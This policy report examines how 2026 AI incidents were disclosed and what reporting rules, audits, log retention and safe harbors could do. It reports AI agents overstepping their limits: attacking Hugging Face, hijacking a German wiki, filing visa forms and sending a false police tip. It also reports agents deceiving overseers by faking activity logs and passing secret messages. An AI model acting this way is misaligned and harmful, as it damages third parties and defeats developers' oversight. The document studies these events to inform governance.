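Sources disagree on the year of most of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. PJ Media's account comes more directly from the department, but it is less flattering to Anthropic, and PJ Media is a partisan outlet. The April date for Anthropic's three breaches comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

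In six of the eleven cases, the developer was the first to tell anyone outside the company. Outsiders were first in three. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own servers, and independent researchers found the agents on the German wiki and at the Education Department. It is unclear who was first in the Medicare portal and RubyGems cases. Journalists didn't uncover any of the nine clear cases on their own, but they filled in details that the developer had left out. Anthropic's October disclosure named none of the organizations involved, and the company said some of them had asked not to be named. The New York Times reported on the visa applications, and the State Department confirmed the number.

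These totals depend on how one groups the events. Anthropic's October disclosure described four types of behavior and more cases than the two in the table, so counting each case separately would raise the developers' share.

All three cases that outsiders found first involve OpenAI, or probably do, while Anthropic disclosed all of its own. Anthropic may be more forthcoming, but OpenAI's agents also did things that were easier for others to see, such as making thousands of public edits to a wiki. The margin of six cases to three is too small, and depends too much on what outsiders happened to look at, to settle the question.

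### Where the time went

For a few incidents, we can separate how long the developer took to notice the problem from how long it then took to disclose it. Where the accounts give only a month, the table shows a range.

| Incident | From the event to the developer noticing | From noticing to telling the affected party | From the event to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 or 9 days | 1 day or less | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
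| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Visa application in May | 4 to 5 months | 8 to 17 days | 4 to 5 months |
| Visa applications in August, if 2025 | About 13 months | 8 to 17 days | About 14 months |
| Visa applications in August, if 2026 | 3 to 9 weeks | 8 to 17 days | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 2 to 4 months | | 3 to 4 months |
| German wiki | | | Almost 4 months |

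Wherever both figures are available, the developer took much longer to notice the incident than to report it. The Philadelphia tip is the clearest example. The police learned of it 81 days after the model sent it and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic was unaware of the incident for 72 of those days.

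A legal deadline would have made little difference here. If New York's 72-hour deadline had run from September 28, the police would have heard on October 1 instead of October 7, shortening the 81-day wait by six days. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline with six days to spare. Neither law would have covered the tip anyway, because nobody was injured. To shorten the wait noticeably, a rule would have to make developers search their logs more often.

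Anthropic still chose to wait nine days after discovery. It may have used the time to check the facts or finish looking for similar cases, and nobody was in danger because the police department's spam filter had caught the message. In an emergency, nine days would be far too long.

### When did OpenAI know?

The date OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack is less certain than the table suggests. On July 16, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company but did not name a developer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own systems on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two breaches were the same incident. OpenAI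 (2026) published its first statement on July 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face learned who was responsible about ten days after the intrusion.

On that timeline, OpenAI was quick once it understood what had happened. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If OpenAI should have recognized those signs as the start of the same problem, it detected the problem at least five weeks before the attack and told nobody. If the signs were unrelated or ambiguous, the July date is still correct.

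Outsiders can't tell which of these readings is right. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, investigate the agents' behavior, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Regulators enforcing any law whose deadline starts at discovery would face the same question, as US regulators did with Tesla's late crash reports.

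The two companies' disclosures also differed in how much detail they gave. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, more than five weeks after its first statement.

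Reports published early may need correcting. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected how long the attack had lasted, which datasets it had affected and which third parties had been involved. He thinks the first notice was about as certain as it should have been at the time. Punishing honest errors in a first report would encourage companies to wait, so the rules should let them file a short notice and correct it later, as the EU's code of practice and the US crash-reporting order both do.

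### Why California said it didn't have to hear

At a California legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in July, with more doubt, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Because the attack injured nobody, only SB 53's deception trigger could apply, and the incident would have to meet all three parts of that trigger.

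The first part is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because public accounts in July didn't say whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence later grew stronger. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

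The second part requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but Arnold and Llerena think this part is arguably met because the test was not designed to provoke a real attack on another company. Mission Local's summary, that SB 53 covers only incidents outside an evaluation, is too broad, because this part excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception.

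The third part, that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial loss far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law addresses. One could answer that the clause was written for warning signs like this, with hundreds of agents attacking a company together, without instructions, while falsifying their records. Even so, an official who disagreed with the developer would have to prove a claim about future disasters.

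Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law puts things in the wrong order, because officials need the information in a report to decide whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of a catastrophe. They also point out that the state laws require a report to contain little more than the date and a short summary. If the attack had been reportable, California might have received less information than OpenAI put on its website, and might have received it later, since 15 days from July 20 would have been August 4.

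The lack of a reporting duty therefore did not delay the news in this case. It mainly meant that California had no formal notice and relied on what OpenAI and others chose to publish. From January, an identical attack could also fall below the matching thresholds in New York and Illinois.

People who agree that the law did not cover the attack disagree about the lesson. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and his office now replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law at all. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 extended. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor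 models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under laws other than SB 53, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims have not been proved in court, and they don't depend on whether SB 53 required a report.

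### Why the EU heard anyway

On July 31 a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were responsible for the attack and said so publicly on July 21, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

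The simplest explanation for the difference is that Europe defines an incident more broadly. The AI Act counts serious harm to property, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California has no equivalent promise.

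*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers doubt the Act covered the attack at all. One likely reason is that the Act mostly excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says the main cause was an internal-only research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available, also took part, which weakens that argument. OpenAI's notice does not prove that the law required one, since a company in doubt may report to be safe, particularly to an authority that keeps the report confidential. The Commission also could not yet have fined OpenAI for staying silent, because its power to do so began on August 2.

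OpenAI's other European cases turned out differently. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report on the German wiki but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". A June report would look prompt, while a September one would have followed the outside researchers' discovery. OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules but concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

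Under the same law, the company therefore filed one notice promptly, filed another on an unknown date, and filed no formal notice of a third incident. All three responses may have been lawful. The company decided each time whether and when to file, and outsiders learned what it had decided only because a spokesperson answered journalists' questions.

The notices also gave the Commission a reason to ask for more. By mid-October, the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites a Euronews report. But the Act doesn't require an independent investigation or a way to share the lessons with other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, identifies both as gaps.

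GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, developers, breached companies and government evaluators, and infers that the reporting laws have important gaps. This inference is weaker than it looks because Europe keeps incident reports confidential and California publishes only yearly totals, so the public would not have seen the reports even if every developer had filed them. The statement by California's officials is much better evidence of a gap.

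### Incidents that nobody has found

The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer's agents can break into another company without triggering California's duty to report, at least as state officials interpret it. The Philadelphia tip shows that a careful developer can take more than two months to notice what its model did. The eleven cases can't show how often either happens, because they include only incidents that came to light.

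The list is also skewed towards incidents that outsiders could see. During the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. The public knows this only because OpenAI published it.

Outsiders affected by an incident can fail to recognize that an AI system caused it. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but neither the Philadelphia police nor the State Department knew that an AI system was responsible until Anthropic told them. A withheld incident may therefore be unlikely to come to light even when it leaves a trace outside the company, because someone must also connect the trace to the developer.

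The number of cases from each developer depends on how hard it searched. In the statement that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and later widened the search to other tests and to less serious behavior. It found the three breaches in the first stage and most of the October cases in the wider search, including forms that models had submitted months earlier. If Anthropic had stopped after the first stage, its record would look better even though its models had behaved the same way.

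The Hugging Face attack probably explains part of the rush of disclosures in the second half of the year, because it prompted developers to look for incidents. Several of the incidents they then published date from the spring, and most of the visa applications may date from 2025. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed their own cases within weeks of the attack. The timing of the announcements is therefore weak evidence of whether agents were misbehaving more often in July than in April.

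For the same reason, silence from other developers doesn't show whether they had incidents. Government testing is a partial check because it doesn't depend on the developer's own search. On September 28, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These were not incidents, since nothing real was at risk, and the rates don't predict how often the model would do this in normal use. But running the same test on every developer's models would allow a comparison that isn't possible from their disclosures.

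## What makes a firm report when it could stay silent?

A firm that cares only about money reports an incident when reporting costs less than the penalty for withholding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Lawmakers can raise the penalty, but no one can fine a firm for an incident that never comes to light. They can also make discovery more likely or reporting cheaper, and other industries have tried both.

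### Reports from victims

An organization attacked by an AI agent has a strong reason to look for the intruder and no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents on its servers and published a notice before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. A regulator that collects reports from victims can compare them with developers' reports, much as inspectors used hospital bills to find falls that nursing homes had not reported.

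Victims can't report what happens only on the developer's own servers. Some may not realize that a machine was responsible, as with the Philadelphia police, and others may prefer to keep quiet. Only about a fifth of the Hive gang's victims had gone to law enforcement.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends "inbound reporting channels" among other preparations, according to National Law Review. Outsiders can use these channels to tell a developer that one of its agents may be misbehaving. The guidance is voluntary, and if the developer ignores the message, it doesn't help the government learn of the problem. Once CIRCIA's reporting duty takes effect, the government should learn through it of substantial attacks by AI agents on companies in critical sectors.

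### Employees who speak up

Employees can expose incidents that leave no trace outside the company. Suppose ten people know about a withheld incident and each has a 3 percent chance of telling a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is about 26 percent. If only two people know, it falls to 6 percent. A company can therefore reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people, and it may do so unintentionally if software reads most of its logs. Employees also can't report an incident that nobody has noticed.

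The best evidence on whistleblowers comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries without rewards for whistleblowers. In health care, a person who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

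Among whistleblowers whose names were public, 82 percent said that after speaking up they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. AI companies can also threaten employees financially, because employees receive much of their pay as shares. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost vested shares for criticizing the company.

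California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who warn the authorities or their managers of a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the act. But the ban covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a faked log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. If state officials are right that the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported, keeping quiet about it would not have broken SB 53, so the general law might not have done much to protect an engineer who spoke up.

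The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips. In September 2026, New York's attorney general issued an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI developers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In November the same office created a unit to lead its enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers. None of these measures offers employees a reward like the one in health care.

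### Auditors and evaluators inside the firm

An outside auditor can read the logs and internal messages that a company never makes public. It can catch incidents that managers have withheld or wrongly classed as minor, and test whether the company's monitoring works. An evaluator based permanently inside the company could also follow events as they happen, the way federal inspectors do at nuclear plants.

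Auditors' findings depend on what they are allowed to examine. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Evaluators may also have something to hide. Anthropic's evaluation partner shared in the misunderstanding that left test machines online, so it had a stake in how the incident was described.

Who pays the auditor matters as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other technicians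 repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

The federal government has been considering a weaker arrangement. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC in October that independent auditors could report their findings to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. But if auditors report only to the board, the chance of discovery rises only if the board passes on bad news or officials regularly ask to see the findings.

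Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside evaluations of their models, with some exceptions, but evaluating a model doesn't involve searching a company's records for unreported incidents. No frontier AI law yet requires evaluators who work inside the firm. Anthropic's draft bill, with its regular outside reviews, would come close.

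### Logs that last long enough

Investigators need records, and developers need them to find their own incidents. Some AI companies promise business customers that they will delete conversations after about 30 days. The table shows which of the 2026 incidents a developer could still have found in its logs, given how long it took to notice each one.

| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | Logs kept for 30 days | Logs kept for six months |
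|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 or 9 days | Found | Found |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | Missed | Found |
| Visa application in May | 4 to 5 months | Missed | Found |
| Visa applications in August, if 2025 | About 13 months | Missed | Missed |

Anthropic must have kept its test transcripts longer than any of these periods, or it couldn't have found the cases. A developer with a short retention period would have fewer records and could truthfully say that it knew of no incidents.

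The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed this and the other rules for such systems. Signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose models promise to keep the data they gather when tracking serious incidents for at least five years. That promise doesn't help if the developer deleted the raw logs before it noticed the incident. In the United States, SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois don't set how long a developer must keep its agents' logs. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

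Keeping logs longer puts customers' privacy at risk, because logs of their conversations contain private information that a thief or a prosecutor may want. A rule could start with logs from training and testing, which contain much less customer data and recorded several of the worst incidents of 2026. Developers also need to store logs on systems that their agents can't change, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

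### Tracing an agent to its developer

Someone who finds an odd visa form or a strange edit on a website needs to know whom to ask. Developers could help by having their agents sign every request they send to a website. Each developer would sign with a secret key and publish a matching key that lets anyone check the signature. The State Department could then have seen within minutes that the incomplete forms came from an Anthropic system.

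A signature works only while the agent uses the developer's normal connection. An agent that breaks into another computer and runs from there would leave no signature, and neither would a stolen or open-weight model. Tracing would therefore work much better for blunders than for escapes. It could still have removed some doubt in 2026, when Transluce could only presume that the agents that attacked the Education Department's website were OpenAI's.

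GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents, but none of the frontier laws in Europe or the American states does so. A simpler rule would let a victim send a developer the time of an event and the text the victim received, and require the developer to search its logs for a match. This would also work for some agents that had hidden their identity, if the logs still existed and were accurate.

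These methods can be effective together even if each is weak. Suppose a firm would lose $5 million by reporting an incident and $30 million if somebody caught it withholding the report.

| Who might reveal the incident | Chance | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 10% | $3 million | Withhold |
| Employee only | 10% | $3 million | Withhold |
| Auditor only | 15% | $4.5 million | Withhold |
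| Employee or auditor | 24% | $7.1 million | Report |
| Any of the three | 31% | $9.3 million | Report |

The figures assume that the victim, the employee and the auditor act independently. In practice, employees are also likely to talk about incidents that victims notice, so the combined chance would be lower. The employee and the auditor matter most when an incident has no outside victim, because the victim's chance is then zero.

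### NASA's bargain with pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others who see something unsafe. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

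NASA's aviation safety reporting form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They stamp the strip with the date, send it back as proof of filing and keep no copy. They remove other details that could identify the people or companies involved before they add the report to a public database. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter. It doesn't protect reports of accidents or crimes this way and passes them on to the authorities.

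The returned strip is useful if the FAA discovers the mistake by other means. FAA rules prevent the agency from using the report itself as evidence, and the agency also waives any fine or suspension if the violation meets four conditions:

- it was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years
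- the person filed the report within 10 days

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. A pilot who thinks an air traffic controller noticed the mistake therefore has a good reason to file quickly.

That incentive is one reason nobody can use the report counts to calculate how dangerous flying is. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 50,000 times a year and report 10 percent of these errors, or 5,000. The next year the FAA gets better at spotting the errors, and worried pilots report 30 percent of them. Reports rise to 15,000, although flying is as safe as before. The system also excludes accidents by design. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is. The reports can show that a problem exists, such as several crews misreading the same chart, and that is often enough information to fix the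 chart.

### Inspections and confessions at the EPA

The EPA has made companies a similar offer since 1995 under its Audit Policy. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that the government or a plaintiff had already found or was about to find.

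Most violations disclosed under the policy were minor, but the policy let researchers study which companies confess. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that used the policy with others that didn't. Facilities were more likely to confess if the authorities had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. They were also more likely to confess if they were promised immunity for the violations they disclosed. So both sides of the reporting condition seemed to matter, and leniency worked better when a firm had reason to think inspectors might come.

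Another possible explanation is that inspections increase reporting by teaching companies the rules rather than by frightening them. An inspected company may recognize violations it had overlooked.

Self-reporting is more valuable if the firm then improves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that had not. The facilities that disclosed went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators later inspected them less often, which the improvement seemed to justify. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice to concentrate inspections on firms that report nothing.

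The companies chose to confess, however, and managers who have already decided to clean up may be more willing to confess. Matching similar facilities can't fully remove that difference. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a related study by the same two researchers, found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. A regulator may therefore be able to frighten a firm into confessing without changing how it behaves. Even a reluctant confession is useful in an incident record, though, because other firms can still learn from it.

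### A legal shield that keeps expiring

A company that shares bad news may risk more than fines. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of the other risks. A company that shares information about a cyber threat in the way the law prescribes can't be held liable for sharing it. The law also protects companies from antitrust claims when they share such information with competitors, exempts it from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

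The law also protects some kinds of monitoring. Without that protection, a company that monitors its own network could break rules against wiretapping or surveillance, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The shield covers only the act of sharing. If a developer told other companies how its agent broke into a server, the server's owner couldn't sue over the warning but could still sue over the break-in. The law is also limited to cybersecurity, so it probably wouldn't cover a warning about an agent that sends false tips to the police.

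Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown in the fall of 2025. In its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026), CSC 2.0, a group that tracks federal cybersecurity reforms, blamed weaker liability protections and lapsed contracts for straining trust between companies and the government. The sharing provisions were back in force by April 2026, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) still warned companies that their liability was uncertain. In September Congress passed a stopgap measure that extended the law only until early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

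Information that companies share before the protection expires stays protected. But a company that discovers an incident shortly before the expiry date can't be sure that a warning it sends next week will have the same protection, so its lawyers may tell it to wait.

The same worry arises with Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse in which AI developers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure share newly discovered vulnerabilities and information about how models behave. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that companies will hesitate to take part if sharing exposes them to liability or antitrust claims. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show how many companies have held back.

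### The November 2026 advice on liability

The Super Intelligence Force met at the White House on November 12, 2026, and urged federal agencies to be lenient with companies after cyberattacks. A month earlier, it had warned AI companies against reporting late. News accounts disagree about which companies would benefit from the leniency.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for serious security incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer. The article says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report such incidents. CNA's report, based on a statement from an administration spokesperson, says members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks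 without fear of legal consequences. Separately, they heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the report doesn't mention legal relief for those developers.

The evidence favors the second account. The spokesperson's statement was on the record, and the task force's reported reasoning also points to victims. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the advice concerns companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. He quotes a reference to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes companies that were broken into, not a company whose agent broke in. An AI developer could benefit if it were attacked, but the advice seems to offer OpenAI nothing for what its agents did to Hugging Face. The 12-month period rests on the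 unnamed official's account.

Leniency towards victims could still put pressure on developers to report. If a bank can safely tell the government that an AI agent attacked it, the government is more likely to learn about the agent even if its developer says nothing.

The bank still faces other risks. Customers can sue, and state attorneys general don't take instructions from the task force. Legal 500 notes that a few states have filed or are considering lawsuits over AI agents' intrusions into other organizations' websites.

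Unlike NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, the task force also includes the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which has moved towards legal action against AI companies over product safety. The chair attended the November meeting, and a developer might reasonably wonder whether the FTC would read its report.

### Safe harbors for AI developers

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage developers to report early and candidly. A pilot makes sense because nobody yet has good evidence of how AI developers would respond, but it would be hard to evaluate. If reports rose after a safe harbor began, the cause could be more agents, better monitoring or a scandal like the one in July. A government could learn more by protecting only some kinds of report, such as near misses, and having auditors count all kinds before and after the protection begins.

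The effect of the safe harbor would depend heavily on which costs it removes. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $1 million in fines and $4 million in lawsuits and lost business. Waiving the fine would reduce the total from $5 million to $4 million. The developer would then report if staying silent would cost $4.5 million on average, but not if it would cost only $2 million. Fines under the American state laws are so low that waiving them would rarely change a developer's decision. Keeping reports out of court, as Moran's bill would, could remove much more of the cost, at least for incidents that plaintiffs couldn't prove in another way.

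### Does immunity shelter negligence?

The most obvious objection to a safe harbor is that it would benefit careless firms. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of an incident each year, and a precaution costing $300,000 would prevent it. If an incident costs the developer $5 million, it expects to lose $500,000 a year and will buy the precaution. If a safe harbor cuts the cost to $1.9 million, the expected loss falls to $190,000 and the precaution is no longer worth buying.

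There is a real danger that a safe harbor will make firms that would have reported anyway less careful. The danger is much smaller for firms that would have stayed silent. If such a firm has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and would then lose $10 million, an incident costs it only $2 million on average, or $200,000 a year if it has one incident every ten years. It wouldn't have bought a precaution that costs more than that, so the safe harbor makes almost no difference to its carelessness and adds its incident to the record.

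A safe harbor should therefore cover incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden and exclude those that were about to come out anyway. The EPA roughly does this by requiring a company to disclose a violation before others find it. The EPA also refuses to forgive serious harm, and the FAA refuses to forgive deliberate violations. These exceptions limit the protection for negligence, but each one makes a company less sure that its own incident qualifies, and a company with a serious incident has the most reason to doubt it. The November advice has a similar weakness, because a company's lawyers and an agency could dispute for months what counts as "reasonable protections."

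Another answer is to protect the report but still let victims sue over the conduct, as Moran's bill would. Victims are then no worse off than if the company had stayed silent, though they may feel worse off because a government office holds proof of what happened to them and can't let them use it.

### Does confidentiality leave the public uninformed?

Confidential reporting can keep people from learning about dangers that affect them. A hospital choosing an AI system, or a town whose police received a false tip from one, gets no benefit from a report it can't see. Officials can also use secrecy to hide their own inaction, for example when a regulator has received five warnings about an AI agent and done nothing.

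NASA's aviation reporting system keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes much of what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents openly and names the airline. In California and the EU, the secrecy of AI incident reports now hides the lessons as well as the names. AI developers could instead have a confidential channel for mistakes, as aviation does, and a required public investigation once an incident is serious enough.

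A developer can warn victims without telling the public. If it discovers that its model sent a police department a false tip, it could warn the department that day and still file a confidential report about why the model sent it. If the law excused developers from warning victims in return for a report, it would protect firms by letting them withhold information from the people who most need it.

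Removing a developer's name also may not hide its identity. Few companies train frontier models, and a description of thousands of agents using a German wiki as a message board would identify the company at once. A regulator would have to either omit so much detail that other developers might learn little, or wait to publish until the company had fixed the problem and dealt with the victims. If the regulator waited, other developers would eventually learn more than they would under permanent secrecy, but they could repeat the mistake in the meantime. For urgent hazards, a regulator could send the technical details directly to other developers, as INPO does for nuclear plants, and publish the full account later.

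## Under what conditions do lessons from other sectors hold for AI developers?

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has collected more than two million reports since the 1970s. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it for American railroads, with NASA running that system too. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some joined and then left because they thought it achieved little. Railroads differ greatly in size, so the count may understate the system's reach. Still, a design that works in one industry can work poorly in a closely related one.

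### What researchers took from other industries

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe the railroad scheme in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It examines seven design choices in each system: its goal, who files and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to be reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

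A single reporting system rarely does well at both collecting candid reports and holding firms to account. People report more candidly when nobody will punish them, but accountability requires names and penalties, so a government that wants both may need separate systems. NASA's aviation incident reporting system may also not be the right model for AI. Competition may discourage AI developers from sharing information, and AI incidents can happen in any industry. The labor unions that help run some of the Federal Aviation Administration's other voluntary programs barely exist at AI companies. A close partnership between developers and their regulator might also give the developers too much influence over it.

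Wei and Heim's method is suited to showing which reporting designs exist and where each goes wrong. It can't show that reporting made any industry safer, because they chose industries with well-established reporting systems and had no comparison group without them. They also say they did not weigh costs against benefits. The closest evidence they cite on effects is a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent.

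Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transportation and digital security, then checked 11 existing systems for the design features that the studies favored. They recommend requiring reports from the main AI developers, who know most about how their models work, and inviting voluntary reports from businesses and users. The 11 systems have such features, which shows that governments can run them but gives little evidence of what share of incidents they catch.

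In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) compare incident reporting in health care, transportation and cybersecurity. They propose mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports of events the mandate doesn't cover, and a channel for reports from the public. All three would follow a single national standard, and an independent agency would investigate serious incidents.

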